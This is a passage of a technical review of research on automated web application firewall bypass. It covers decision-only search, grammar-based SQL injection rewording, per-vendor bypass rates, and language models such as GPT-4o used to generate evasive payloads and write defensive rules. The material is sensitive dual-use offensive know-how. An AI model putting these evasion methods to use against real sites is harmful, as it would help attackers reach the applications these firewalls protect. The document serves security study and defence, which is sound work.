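An outsider who tests a commercial firewall usually has decision-only access, meaning they can see whether the firewall blocks or passes each request but don't see a score. Researchers have built programs that search for payloads that get through under these conditions, and have tested them on ModSecurity, two organisations' own firewalls and several cloud services. Most of these firewalls rely on hand-written rules, so the results are better evidence about the search methods than about classifiers.

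### Why the search has no slope to follow

Let f(x) be the score a firewall gives a payload, and let t be its threshold. A tester with decision-only access sees only

d(x) = 1 (blocked) if f(x) is above t, and 0 (passed) otherwise

If the firewall had returned only "blocked" (1) or "passed" (0), the scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.84 and 0.47 in the example WAF-A-MoLE search would have appeared as 1, 1, 1 and 0. In *A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls*, Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a sophisticated search does no better than random guessing when the score stays the same from one attempt to the next.

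How bad that is depends on how rare bypasses are. In *RAT*, Amouei, Rezvani and Fateh (2021) sent 2.4 million SQL injection payloads to ModSecurity. When they placed the payloads in the web address, about 0.007% got through, or one in 14,000. A tester choosing at random would need about that many requests to find the first bypass. But on a modified ModSecurity that protected a real educational service, random choice found a bypass after about five blocked payloads.

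A tester can partly make up for the missing score by learning from the firewall's past responses which payload features tend to go with passing. The tester can also organise the possible changes so that few requests are wasted on broken payloads. ML-Driven and RAT rely mainly on learning, and AdvSQLi mainly on organising the changes.

### Learning from past answers

ML-Driven, which Appelt and colleagues published in full in 2018, starts with random payloads generated from a grammar, a set of rules for building valid SQL fragments. It sends them to the firewall and labels each one "passed" or "blocked". It then breaks every payload into slices, the pieces from which the grammar built it. For example, the slices of the harmless condition `price > 10` would include the column name, the comparison sign and the number.

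A decision tree, or a forest of them, learns from these examples which combinations of slices go with passing. For example, payloads might tend to pass if they contain slice 5 and lack slice 3. The model can then estimate any new payload's probability of passing, which is used in place of the score that the firewall doesn't show. Later researchers have used models that imitate a firewall to help write new rules for it.

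The program selects payloads with an estimated probability above 80% and changes one slice at a time, leaving alone the slices that the model considers important. Each generation has 4,000 new payloads, shared out according to the estimates:

new versions of payload x = 4,000 × P(x) / (sum of P over all selected payloads)

If three payloads have estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the first gets 1,440 new versions and the others get 1,280 each. The program sends them all to the firewall, retrains the model on the results and repeats the process.

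ML-Driven tries to find as many different bypassing payloads as possible, so that an administrator can see what the rules miss. Because it doesn't try to get a particular attack through, its results are counts of payloads, not success rates per attack. Appelt and colleagues tested it on ModSecurity with the CRS, using nine input fields from three applications. In just under three hours, it found about 1,000 bypassing payloads per field, roughly ten times as many as random generation. The popular testing tool sqlmap sent about 3,270 payloads per field, and none got through.

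The second test used a financial institution's firewall, which first checks the format of each input and then looks for known attack patterns. ML-Driven found bypasses for 29 of the 75 fields tested. Allowlists protected the other 46 by accepting only strict formats, such as 16 to 19 digits for a card number. No payload in the grammar could match these formats, so a better search would not have helped. Fields such as postal addresses can't have such strict rules because they must accept almost any text.

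Learning also failed to help where bypasses were very rare. In two fields limited to eight characters, random generation found about 40 bypassing payloads and ML-Driven found about 30. ML-Driven's model had only 15 to 30 bypassing payloads to learn from, against as many as 6,000 blocked ones. On such data, a model can be right more than 99% of the time by predicting "blocked" for everything.

RAT tries to avoid this problem by learning from blocked payloads from the start. It chooses payloads from a fixed collection instead of rewording them. It first sorts the collection into groups of similar payloads, 25 for SQL injection and 46 for cross-site scripting. It then chooses which group to try using a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. RAT gains 1 point for each pass and loses half a point for each block. At first it picks groups mostly at random,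 and later it favours those with the highest average score. Within a group, it picks the payload that has least in common with those already blocked.

On ModSecurity, RAT needed an average of 142 blocked attempts to find its first bypass with an SQL injection payload in the web address, about a hundredth of what random choice would need. Within 30,000 requests, it found 95% of the bypassing payloads in the collection, while Amouei and colleagues' own version of ML-Driven found at most 49%. But RAT was slightly slower than random choice to find a first SQL injection bypass on the educational service's firewall, where bypasses were common. The researchers did not check whether the payloads would have worked in an application.

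Amouei and colleagues say that RAT alone can test only rule-based firewalls. This is probably because RAT treats a fragment as harmless once any payload containing it has passed. That is reasonable for a rule that looks for a fixed pattern, but a classifier may pass or block the same fragment depending on the text around it. Amouei and colleagues suggest combining RAT with a rewording program such as WAF-A-MoLE.

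### How AdvSQLi rewrites a payload

AdvSQLi starts with a payload that the firewall blocks and searches for a version that has the same effect but passes. Qu, Ling and Wu presented an earlier version of the method, *AutoSpear*, at a security conference in 2022, and the full paper followed in 2024.

Besides damaging some queries, WAF-A-MoLE's find-and-replace edits can miss places that the program could have changed. A program that looks for `price>10`, for example, will overlook `price > 10`. AdvSQLi instead parses the payload into a tree. For a harmless query, a simplified tree looks like this:

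```
query
├─ SELECT
├─ name          (locked)
├─ FROM
├─ products      (locked)
├─ WHERE
└─ condition
   ├─ price      (locked)
   ├─ >
   └─ 10
```

The program locks names of tables and the like, because changing them would change the result. It also leaves alone the beginning and end of a payload, which fit it into the application's own query. For every other part of the tree, a context-free grammar lists replacements that mean the same. A tiny grammar for the condition could be:

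```
condition → price > ten | ten < price
ten       → 10 | 5 + 5 | ( ten )
```

The arrow means "can become" and the bar means "or". Every condition that this grammar can produce selects the same products. The last option contains `ten` again, so the grammar can keep adding brackets and produce an unlimited number of versions. To keep payloads from growing forever, AdvSQLi lowers an option's weight each time it uses that option, for instance by half.

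The grammar preserves a payload's effect only if its rules are right, and Qu and colleagues wrote them by hand. To check the rules, they reworded the same 100 working attacks they had used to test WAF-A-MoLE. They ran about 10,000 reworded payloads against six vulnerable web services with two versions of the MySQL database, and compared the results with the originals'. Every reworded payload still worked, unlike many of WAF-A-MoLE's.

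They did not run this check on the two large public datasets behind their success rates, because those attacks were written for many different databases and applications. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee every reworded payload keeps its original effect. The success rates therefore depend on a grammar that passed a sizeable test on other payloads.

### How AdvSQLi chooses what to try

To search the versions, AdvSQLi uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. It treats rewording as a game in which each move replaces one part of the payload. The program picks a promising sequence of moves, adds a new move, plays on at random to the end of the game and looks at the result. It then updates its records for all the moves that led there. To decide which move to explore, it compares them by

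Q / N + c × √(2 ln M / N)

where Q is the total reward the move has earned, N is how often the program has tried it, M is how often it has tried all the moves at that point, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose c is 0.5, and one move has earned 3 points in ten tries while another has earned 0.4 points in two. Their values are about 0.65 and 0.99, so the program explores the second, although its average reward is lower.

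With score access, one blocked payload can earn a higher reward than another. With decision-only access, if every blocked payload earns zero, the first term is zero for all moves until something passes. The formula then only spreads the attempts evenly. This avoids wasting requests on one part of the tree, but gives the program no indication of whether it is getting closer to a payload that passes.

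### Results on classifiers

When Qu and colleagues tested AdvSQLi on machine-learning classifiers, they gave it the confidence scores. The table shows the percentage of initially blocked attacks that got past the CNN and LSTM described earlier. The first three columns of results are for a false positive rate of 1%, and the last is for 0.1%. "Random" is a version of AdvSQLi that uses the same grammar without the guided search.

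| Classifier and dataset | Random | WAF-A-MoLE | AdvSQLi | AdvSQLi at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, first dataset | 7.94% | 9.34% | 26.46% | 34.90% |
| CNN, second dataset | 12.48% | 25.16% | 35.97% | 56.78% |
| LSTM, first dataset | 9.34% | 10.18% | 23.62% | 26.03% |
| LSTM, second dataset | 20.57% | 36.50% | 78.80% | 91.36% |

AdvSQLi also got every attack past WAF-Brain at these false positive rates, but that classifier was already weak. The LSTM's results show that a classifier can block nearly all attacks in their original wording and still miss most of them when reworded. On the second dataset, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it blocked 99.9% of the unaltered attacks, but AdvSQLi got 91% of those past it.

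On the first dataset, though, about three quarters of the attacks failed against both networks at a false positive rate of 1%. Letting AdvSQLi make 20 changes instead of 10 raised the attacks' success rates by less than one percentage point. Results differ so much between datasets that no single figure can describe how well either kind of network resists rewording.

Qu and colleagues also tried two defences on the CNN with the first dataset. Normalising the text, by making letter case uniform and removing comments and control characters, lowered AdvSQLi's success rate only from 26.46% to 25.18%. Retraining the classifier with 1,341 payloads that had evaded it lowered the rate to 18.36%. But the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 99.90% to 96.10%, which means it made 39 times as many errors. The researchers call the drop slight, but it could be serious for a busy website.

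### Results on cloud firewalls

For the decision-only test, Qu and colleagues bought or installed seven firewalls and placed each in front of their own vulnerable website. Four were rule sets for AWS's firewall, from AWS itself, F5, Fortinet and Cyber Security Cloud. The rest were Cloudflare's paid service, Wallarm's firewall, and ModSecurity with the CRS. According to their conference slides, Qu and colleagues used default settings, which for ModSecurity meant CRS 3.3.2 at paranoia level 1, and allowed up to 100 requests per attack.

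They sent each payload as a plain value and also inside JSON, a format that many modern sites use for structured data. The table shows results for the second dataset, with payloads in the web address. "Missed" is the share of unaltered attacks that passed, and "evaded" is the share of blocked attacks that passed after AdvSQLi reworded them.

| Firewall | Plain: missed | Plain: evaded | JSON: missed | JSON: evaded |
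|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 8.2% | 14.39% | 63.4% | 99.73% |
| F5 rules on AWS | 45.1% | 79.60% | 43.7% | 82.06% |
| Cyber Security Cloud rules on AWS | 37.1% | 70.27% | 37.1% | 70.91% |
| Fortinet rules on AWS | 14.2% | 55.19% | 15.7% | 81.24% |
| Cloudflare | 18.8% | 32.43% | 29.2% | 58.13% |
| Wallarm | 6.5% | 33.94% | 6.4% | 34.01% |
| ModSecurity with CRS | 3.3% | 10.88% | 30.9% | 58.32% |

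Combining the two figures gives the total share of attacks that can get through. For the F5 rules with plain payloads, it is 45.1% + 54.9% × 0.796, or about 89%. For ModSecurity, it is about 14%.

The format of a request often mattered more than the wording of the attack. Before AdvSQLi changed any of the attacks, AWS's rules stopped most of those sent as plain values but missed nearly two thirds of the same attacks sent in JSON. One member of the ModSecurity team told the researchers that the program was designed not to read JSON inside a web address. A better classifier or rules can't make up for a firewall that doesn't unpack the text properly.

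ModSecurity's good result with plain payloads may partly reflect how strict it is. Qu and colleagues did not measure the commercial firewalls' false positive rates. In Check Point's later comparison, ModSecurity blocked far more legitimate requests than Cloudflare, though that test used different versions and settings. Qu and colleagues warn that their limited settings and samples can't fully represent how well each vendor's product protects a site.

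Without scores, the guided search had less of an advantage over random rewording with the same grammar. Against the CNN and LSTM at a false positive rate of 1%, it had succeeded 2.5 to 3.8 times as often. Against the seven firewalls, it succeeded at most slightly more than twice as often, and in some tests with Cloudflare the difference was less than one percentage point. A smaller advantage would be expected without scores to guide the search, but the firewalls also differ from the classifiers in other ways. The comparison is also rough because the paper is inconsistent about how many attempts the random version had against the classifiers.

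AdvSQLi needed about 10 requests on average to get an attack past ModSecurity, while a random version of WAF-A-MoLE needed 19 to 33. These averages cover only the attacks on which both programs succeeded, so they describe the easier cases.

None of this shows how well a classifier would withstand a decision-only search. Qu and colleagues gave AdvSQLi the scores when they tested classifiers, and most of the firewalls they tested without scores use rules. The closest case is Wallarm, which they describe as using machine learning to supplement its rules. AdvSQLi bypassed Wallarm with 17% to 34% of the attacks that the firewall had initially blocked, depending on the dataset and format.

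### What the vendors changed

The results describe products as they were in early 2022. The figures in the 2024 paper are almost identical to those in the 2022 slides, and all seven vendors had confirmed the flaws by then. F5 updated its rules within three weeks of the report and Wallarm within about a month. Cloudflare said it had "deployed some changes" but gave no details. AWS, Fortinet and Cyber Security Cloud promised improvements, and ModSecurity's developers planned to add the missing JSON support. The researchers did not publish a retest after the fixes. Newer tests, such as *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, cover other firewall versions.

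The results also don't extend to everything these vendors sell. According to Dark Reading's *Transforming SQL Queries Bypasses WAF Security* (2022), standalone products such as Fortinet's FortiWeb often did not share the flaws of the rule sets on AWS. The article mistakenly gives the tool's success rates as 3% to 63%, which are the shares of unaltered attacks that the firewalls missed.

### How many requests can an attacker send?

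A search against a real website may be cut off before it finishes. In the talk *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice in Intelligently Bypassing WAF*, Chi (2022), a researcher at the security company Sangfor, points out that commercial firewalls can block an IP address after too many attacks, while many research methods need a huge number of attempts. A site may also suspend an account or limit how fast a visitor can send requests.

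How much a limit helps depends on how many holes the firewall has. Suppose that it cuts off an attacker after 20 blocked payloads, and that each random attempt has the same independent chance p of passing. The attacker's chance of getting one through in time is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

For ModSecurity in the RAT study, where p was about 0.007%, this is 0.14%. For the educational service's firewall, where a random payload passed after about five failures, it is over 97%. A limit on attempts therefore adds a lot of protection to a firewall that is already hard to bypass, but very little to one that is easy to bypass. The limit would stop ML-Driven, which sends 4,000 payloads per generation, long before its model became useful. But AdvSQLi's successes against ModSecurity took about 10 requests on average, so the limit would not stop many of them.

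Logging works more slowly. Dozens of blocked variants of one payload stand out in a log, and an administrator who sees them can look for the flaw they target. This helps only if they read the log before a variant passes or soon afterwards.

The studies hardly faced these obstacles. Appelt and colleagues used a replica of the financial institution's firewall, with logging and encryption switched off to save time. It answered in 11 to 17 milliseconds, compared with 180 to 855 for the real system, and they adjusted their timings for the difference. Amouei and colleagues ran ModSecurity on their own machines. They also tested the educational service over the internet, where each run sent 30,000 payloads at about 0.74 seconds each and took around six hours. They report no blocking. Qu and colleagues cite limits on probing as a reason to use few requests, but they attacked their own websites and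 don't report that any firewall cut them off.

An attacker can also do most of the searching away from the target. Chi's team trained its program on firewalls the team had set up, so that the program would need few attempts against a real target. Chi reports almost 100% success against several mainstream firewalls, but doesn't name them or give the number of attempts. Anyone who can buy a subscription to a cloud firewall can put it in front of their own website and practise on the vendor's current rules, as Qu and colleagues did. Only the final attempts would count towards the target's rate limits and appear in its logs. Those attempts could still fail if the target's administrator had chosen different settings or added rules.

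## Turning found bypasses into new rules: GenSQLi, GenXSS and WAFBooster

A defender who finds a bypass before an attacker does can write a rule against it. The research systems GenSQLi, GenXSS and WAFBooster automate both steps. Each one generates attack variants, checks whether they still work, sends them to a firewall, groups similar variants that get through, writes rules against each group and tests the firewall again.

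GenSQLi and GenXSS use large language models to write the attacks. Their targets were the AWS firewall and ModSecurity with the CRS, which both rely mainly on hand-written rules. Their results therefore show what language models can generate, but they don't measure how robust a classifier is. WAFBooster's eight targets also mostly use rules.

### Generating attacks and rules with GPT-4o

In *GenSQLi*, Babaey and Ravindran (2024) gave 11 disguised SQL injection payloads to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for more of the same kind. They had written these examples by hand, keeping only payloads that worked and already got past the firewall. WAF-A-MoLE and AdvSQLi, by contrast, start from payloads that the firewall blocks.

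Babaey and Ravindran (2025) applied the same method to cross-site scripting in *GenXSS*. They checked the SQL payloads on a MySQL database and the scripts on a practice website with deliberate flaws. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| System and model | Generated | Worked | Working payloads that passed ModSecurity | Share of all generated payloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
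| GenSQLi, GPT-4o | 514 | 475 (92.5%) | 422 (89%) | 82% |
| GenSQLi, Gemini Pro | 393 | 209 (53%) | 118 (56.5%) | 30% |
| GenXSS, GPT-4o | 264 | 220 (83%) | 174 (about 80%) | 66% |
| GenXSS, Gemini Pro | 220 | 140 (63%) | 104 (74%) | 47% |

The GenXSS abstract gives Gemini's bypass rate as 63%, but that is the share of its payloads that worked.

The method depends heavily on its starting examples. GenXSS leaves out stored cross-site scripting, such as scripts posted in comments, because the researchers had no example of it that got past ModSecurity.

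A payload that passes one firewall may fail against another. The AWS firewall let through 41% of GenSQLi's working payloads. In three of the five attack categories, it stopped all 127 payloads, though every one had passed ModSecurity. AWS did much worse than ModSecurity against cross-site scripting, stopping only one of the 220 scripts. Switching the database to PostgreSQL also made 270 of the 475 SQL payloads fail, because GPT-4o had written them for MySQL.

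The researchers grouped the payloads by similarity and gave GPT-4o a description of each group, with examples, so that it could write the new rules. When the rules had syntax errors or gaps, the researchers corrected them by revising their instructions to GPT-4o. The papers call this reinforcement learning with human feedback, but that term normally means retraining a model on people's judgements, and here only the instructions changed.

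Grouping the SQL payloads by shared characters produced 23 rules, which stopped 469 of the 475 payloads (99%). Grouping them by distinctive terms produced 28 rules, which stopped only 443. Grouping by distinctive terms worked better for cross-site scripting, where the resulting 15 rules stopped 150 of the 174 scripts that had passed the firewall (86%).

*GenSQLi* describes all 475 SQL payloads as earlier bypasses, although ModSecurity had already blocked 53 of them. This makes little difference to the result, because if the old rules still stopped those 53, the new ones stopped 416 of the remaining 422, which is also about 99%.

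### Why a rebuilt GenSQLi did much worse

The 2026 benchmark *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* includes a version of GenSQLi that its researchers rebuilt from the GenSQLi paper because the original code was not public. This version also used GPT-4o, but only 16.26% of its payloads passed ModSecurity at PL 1. A second version, which used the original 11 examples, reached 39.80%.

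| | Original | Rebuilt | Rebuilt with original examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payloads generated | 514 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Worked on MySQL | 92.5% | 36.96% | 80.97% |
| CRS version | 4.9.0 | 4.8.0 | 4.8.0 |
| Paranoia level | not stated | 1 | 1 |
| Passed ModSecurity | 89% | 16.26% | 39.80% |
| Passed AWS | 40.7% | 16.18% | 40.79% |

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. The original rate covers only payloads that worked. The benchmark's 16.26% corresponds to 813 payloads, so it must be a share of all 5,000, including those that failed on MySQL. About 1,848 of the 5,000 worked. Even if all 813 bypasses were among them, the rate would be

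813 / 1,848 = 44%

The same calculation gives at most 49% for the version with the original examples, so counting and starting examples together can't explain the whole difference from 89%.

The two studies also judged success differently. The benchmark's researchers sorted the 813 bypasses by hand and found that 11.2% were malformed and 29.3% only added an always-true condition. They did not consider the second group a real threat. Such conditions make up roughly 40% of the original study's bypasses. Dismissing them is debatable because an always-true condition can be enough to get past a login check.

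The form of the payloads may matter more. The benchmark's test application put the visitor's input inside quotation marks, so the researchers added a quotation mark to the start of each original example and a comment to the end. These additions could have triggered rules that the original payloads avoided. The sample attack that *GenSQLi* explains in detail goes into a number field and needs no quotation mark to break out, which *GenSQLi* says helped it avoid rules aimed at text fields.

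The CRS version probably doesn't explain the difference in bypass rates, because the original study had the higher rate despite using newer rules. That study probably ran at paranoia level (PL) 1, because it used default settings. The CRS developers write in *a new rule to prevent sql in json* (2023) that they "expect bypasses at the default paranoia level". At PL 2, under 1% of the payloads from either rebuilt version got through.

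The AWS results make the ModSecurity gap harder to explain. With the original examples, the rebuilt version almost exactly matched the original's bypass rate on AWS, although the match may be partly chance because the two rates count different payloads. In the benchmark, ModSecurity let through 39.80% of the payloads, while Coraza, another open-source firewall running the same CRS version at PL 1, let through only 1.22% of the same payloads. Something in the setup other than the rules must have affected the result.

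The published information doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Sending the original 475 payloads through the benchmark's setup would separate the effect of the firewall from that of the generator. The ModSecurity figures don't support the benchmark researchers' claim that their version performed comparably to the original.

### WAFBooster's imitation firewalls

*WAFBOOSTER* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller neural networks instead of a large language model. It first builds a shadow model, a CNN classifier trained to reproduce a particular firewall's decisions on benign and malicious payloads. Each firewall needs a separate shadow model for each type of attack.

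The system can then try many variants on the shadow model, and it sends the real firewall only those that pass. If the two give different results, the system can update the shadow model.

It is unclear how closely the shadow models copied the firewalls, because the published figures measure how often the shadow models were right rather than how often they agreed with the firewalls. ModSecurity blocked 82.9% of the original SQL injection payloads, while its shadow model blocked 97.7%. Wu and colleagues present this as the shadow model outperforming the firewall, but a faithful copy should make the same mistakes.

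A second network, trained on payloads that the firewall had blocked, writes the variants one piece at a time. Many are invalid, so a "payload corrector" compares their words with five common keywords by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. For example, `SELCT` is one edit away from `SELECT`. The corrector discards payloads that are too far from the keywords and repairs closer ones.

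This check is much weaker than running the payload. The corrector leaves distances below four unchanged, so a misspelt keyword can survive. A database would reject a query that begins with `SELCT`, although Wu and colleagues describe misspelling as an evasion tactic. They examined some of the bypasses and found real threats among them, but say it is difficult to confirm that all are usable.

To turn the bypasses into rules, WAFBooster looks for the parts of a payload that affect the firewall's decision. Suppose that a toy firewall blocks every text containing both `SELECT` and `WHERE`, and take this harmless query:

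```
SELECT name FROM products WHERE price > 10
```

To score `WHERE`, the system checks whether the decision changes when it:

- deletes the word
- replaces the word with a placeholder
- removes the word from the end of a text that stops there
- removes the word from the start of a text that begins there

The first three changes alter the toy firewall's decision, but the fourth doesn't, because the text from `WHERE` onwards contains no `SELECT`. `WHERE` therefore scores 3 out of 4, while `price` scores 0. The system groups similar high-scoring pieces, finds the characters that appear in the same order in all of them, and writes a pattern that allows other characters in between. Wu and colleagues call these patterns signatures.

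WAFBooster tested its signatures on 17 combinations of firewall and attack type, covering SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection. The signatures raised the average share of generated payloads that the firewalls rejected from 21% to 96%. For SQL injection on ModSecurity, the share rose from 16% to 96%. The starting figures are low partly because the system had already discarded payloads that its shadow models caught.

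Payloads chosen with one firewall's shadow model often worked about as well against another firewall. ModSecurity rejected 16% of the SQL injection payloads chosen with its own shadow model and 14% of those chosen with the model of Safedog, a commercial firewall. Wu and colleagues conclude that one shadow model can serve several firewalls. But the rates could also be similar because many payloads were too badly broken for most firewalls to recognise as attacks.

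### Whether the repairs work on new attacks

A rule that blocks a list of known payloads may fail to block the next variant. At the extreme, 475 rules that each match one exact text would stop all 475 payloads, but an attacker could get past any of them by adding a space. A fair test therefore needs variants the rule writer has not used, as well as a large sample of legitimate traffic.

| System | Attacks used to test the new rules | Legitimate traffic wrongly blocked |
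|---|---|---|
| GenSQLi | The same 475 payloads behind the rules | 0 of 1,596 requests |
| GenXSS | The same 174 bypasses behind the rules | 0 of 800 requests |
| WAFBooster | Generated bypasses, with no separate fresh set described | 0% reported |

None of the three papers reports testing the repaired firewall against new attacks. The rules match more than exact payloads, since 23 of them stopped 469 payloads, but that doesn't show how many new variants they would stop. GPT-4o could have generated a new batch after the repair, which the cycle Babaey and Ravindran describe allows.

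The tests on legitimate traffic are also weak. If a filter blocks none of n independent legitimate requests, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 0.19% for GenSQLi's 1,596 requests (about 1,900 wrongful blocks per million) and 0.375% for GenXSS's 800 (3,750 per million). These limits assume that the test requests resemble a site's real traffic, and Babaey and Ravindran created GenSQLi's normal requests themselves.

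One of the sample rules in GenSQLi's appendix looks far too broad. It matches any letter or digit followed by an equals sign and another letter or digit, anywhere in the web address. An ordinary address ending in `?page=2` matches, so the rule as printed would block many normal requests. This is hard to reconcile with zero false positives unless the test requests carried their data outside the address.

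WAFBooster's reported false-positive rate of zero also calls for caution, because it probably describes only the new signatures. Before the repair, ModSecurity blocked 1.6% of the benign payloads, and another firewall, naxsi, blocked 32.4%. The repaired firewalls kept their old rules, so they should have blocked at least as many of the same payloads afterwards.

An earlier method, published in 2017 by Appelt, Panichella and Briand in *Automatically Repairing Web Application Firewalls Based on Successful SQL Injection Attacks*, used decision trees like those in ML-Driven to find fragments typical of attacks that bypassed the firewall. A search program then combined the fragments into rules, balancing a high block rate against a low false positive rate.

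The program keeps a set of rules only if no other set does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The administrator can choose, for example, between a set that stops every known attack and one that causes fewer false positives. On ModSecurity and a financial company's firewall, the new rules stopped 54.6% to 98.3% of the earlier bypasses, with false positive rates of 0% to 2%. The researchers describe the repair as partial.

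### Keeping the language model out of the live path

A language model could also inspect each request instead of writing rules in advance. Fu and Williams tested both approaches with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Toward LLM-Driven Rule Generation for Enforcement Systems*, a 2026 study from Virginia Tech.

For each of the 40 malicious requests the researchers tried, Claude wrote a rule that blocked it, given another attempt whenever a rule had syntax errors. Covering unfamiliar attacks was much harder. Rules written for 11 attack types stopped 67.6% of attacks of those types but only 35.9% of SQL injections, which the researchers had withheld when the rules were written. The rules also flagged 17% of the legitimate requests in the second test. These figures don't show how GenSQLi's rules would handle new variants, because a new attack type is harder to block than a rewording of a known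 attack.

The main argument against putting the model in the live path is that it is slow. Claude took about six seconds per request, while the CRS took under a millisecond. Claude was also no better at detection overall, with an F1 score of 0.79 on 200 requests, compared with 0.80 for the CRS at PL 4.

Fu and Williams then built a compromise called VibeWAF. Rules handle the requests they recognise, and Claude examines the rest. After each decision, Claude writes a rule to block or allow similar requests in future. Over about 5,000 requests, the share that the rules could handle rose from 48% to 88%, and the average delay fell below 0.4 seconds. But an average hides how long some visitors wait. If 5% of requests still go to the model and each takes 6.5 seconds, the average is

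0.05 × 6.5 = 0.325 seconds

although one visitor in 20 waits 6.5 seconds.

VibeWAF caught 92.8% of attacks, compared with 79.3% for the CRS, but it also blocked far more legitimate traffic. Its false positive rate, calculated from the published scores, was about a third, against 6% or 7% for the CRS. Some of the requests counted as false positives may have been real attacks, because the test used SR-BH 2020, a dataset labelled partly with the CRS. That labelling also gives the CRS an advantage.

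VibeWAF's rules for allowing traffic also let attacks through. When the researchers introduced SQL injection after VibeWAF had processed other traffic, detection fell sharply because many of the new attacks matched existing allow rules. Those attacks never reached Claude, so it couldn't write rules to block them. Detection recovered to about 80% as other variants reached the model. Fu and Williams suggest moving the model's analysis to a separate process so that visitors don't have to wait for it, but new attacks could then get through until the model has written a rule.

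Amazon already uses a language model to write rules offline. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes an AWS system that drafts rules to detect attacks on newly disclosed vulnerabilities. It generates five candidate rules for each vulnerability and can revise each candidate up to five times. The system also uses the model to check the drafts for flaws. In a comparison on 50 vulnerabilities, this check cut the number of false positive rules by 67% without reducing the number of good ones.

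RuleForge also tests rules on real web traffic, sampling up to five billion records a month. A rule passes only if more than 70% of the IP addresses whose requests it matches have a record of malicious activity. Security engineers then review it. This is a much tougher check than testing against 1,596 invented requests, although the traffic test doesn't cover rules that inspect the body of a request.

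Legitimate traffic can also help in writing the rules. In *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026), a program tests each draft rule on benign requests and gives the language model any that the rule wrongly matches, as counterexamples for the next draft. The resulting rules detected 81.5% of attacks in a test covering 281 known vulnerabilities, with no false positives.

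For some rules, a language model may be unnecessary. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns from trusted traffic what each field should contain, much like an automatic allowlist. In its comparison, a simple statistical method blocked attacks about as well as the language model, without the cost of running one. The learned rules stopped attacks that had got past the CRS on fields with a narrow range of valid input, but false positives were the main limitation on free text.

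## Seven payload generators against ten firewalls: the 2026 benchmark

Karakoc and Yilmaz's May 2026 benchmark, which included the rebuilt GenSQLi, tested seven payload generators against ten firewalls, two of which were classifiers. One generator got 92.49% of its SQL injection payloads past one of the classifiers, while firewalls running the CRS blocked almost everything it produced. This is weaker evidence for hand-written rules over machine learning than it looks, because both classifiers also let through many payloads from a simple generator that used no language model, and at least a third of the payloads behind the 92.49% figure probably didn't work.

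### How the generators work

Karakoc and Yilmaz designed two systems of their own. The first, RADAGAS, gives a language model known examples to build on. The researchers cut public material on SQL injection into short passages, and for each new payload the system retrieves a few that are relevant without repeating each other. It rates each candidate passage by

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

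where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Suppose that λ is 0.7. A passage with a relevance of 0.9 that nearly copies one already chosen, with a similarity of 0.9, gets 0.36. A less relevant passage, at 0.8, with a similarity of only 0.2 gets 0.50, so the system picks that one.

The language model then writes a payload based on the retrieved passages. RADAGAS runs it on a deliberately vulnerable application with a MySQL database and discards it if it causes an error or is too similar to earlier payloads. The three versions of RADAGAS use GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

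The second system, RefleXQLi, starts without examples. GPT-4o reasons through a plan before writing each payload, and a second model acts as a critic.

The other three generators were included for comparison. They were the rebuilt GenSQLi, GPT-4o without retrieved examples or a critic, and a generator the researchers call "traditional", which builds payloads from fixed rules and uses no language model.

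None of the generators gets feedback on whether a firewall blocked its earlier payloads, so the benchmark is not an adaptive test. RADAGAS gets feedback from the database and RefleXQLi from its critic, but neither source shows whether one wording came closer to passing the firewall than another. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes an adaptive test, in which the company's tester adjusted each request to what the firewall had blocked or passed and found gaps that a fixed test might have missed.

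The benchmark is large, but smaller than a reader would expect from its headline numbers. The 240,000 payloads all come from RADAGAS, which the researchers ran five times with each of 48 combinations of settings, generating 1,000 payloads per run. The published bypass rates for each version of RADAGAS cover only the 5,000 payloads from its best combination. The other generators also produced 5,000 each. The researchers reached 2.2 million tests by sending about 200,000 payloads to each of ten firewalls and one database.

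### What the ten firewalls were

Six of the ten firewalls were ModSecurity and Coraza running the same rule set, CRS 4.8.0, each at paranoia levels (PL) 1, 2 and 3. The other four were AWS, Cloudflare and two classifiers, WAF-Brain and CNN-WAF.

WAF-Brain, the character-reading neural network that WAF-A-MoLE evaded in seven rounds, was never a finished product. Its download page, PyPI's *WAF-brain*, lists version 1.0.0-alpha and has only the word "TODO" under "Overview". The project's code, BBVA's *waf-brain* (2018), is recorded as last changed in November 2020.

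CNN-WAF is harder to identify. Karakoc and Yilmaz describe it as a convolutional neural network that classifies SQL injection patterns, and they cite *Detecting web attacks with end-to-end deep learning* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) as its source. But the detector in that paper runs inside a Java application and records which functions the application calls while handling a request, rather than reading the payload. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reproduce it, learns from records of normal behaviour. It reproduces unfamiliar behaviour less accurately, and the system flags a request when the error is too large.

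That approach could in principle cope better with rewording, because a reworded payload with the same effect should cause much the same function calls. However, Pan and colleagues found that monitoring slowed several web services by 5% to 20%. CNN-WAF seems to be a classifier that reads the text of a query, so neither point applies to it, and its origin remains unclear.

The Cloudflare results have a similar gap, because Karakoc and Yilmaz don't name the plan they used. Cloudflare recommends using its rules together with its classifier, the WAF Attack Score, because attackers can modify a known payload until it no longer matches a rule. But according to Cloudflare's feature list, Free and Pro customers don't get the score, and Business customers get only one of its fields. The reported figures may therefore describe the rules alone.

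The benchmark also sent no legitimate traffic to the firewalls, so it did not measure false positive rates, and a firewall that blocked every request would have ranked first.

### Results by firewall

The table shows the percentage of each generator's payloads that passed. GPT-4o without examples or a critic appears as "plain GPT-4o".

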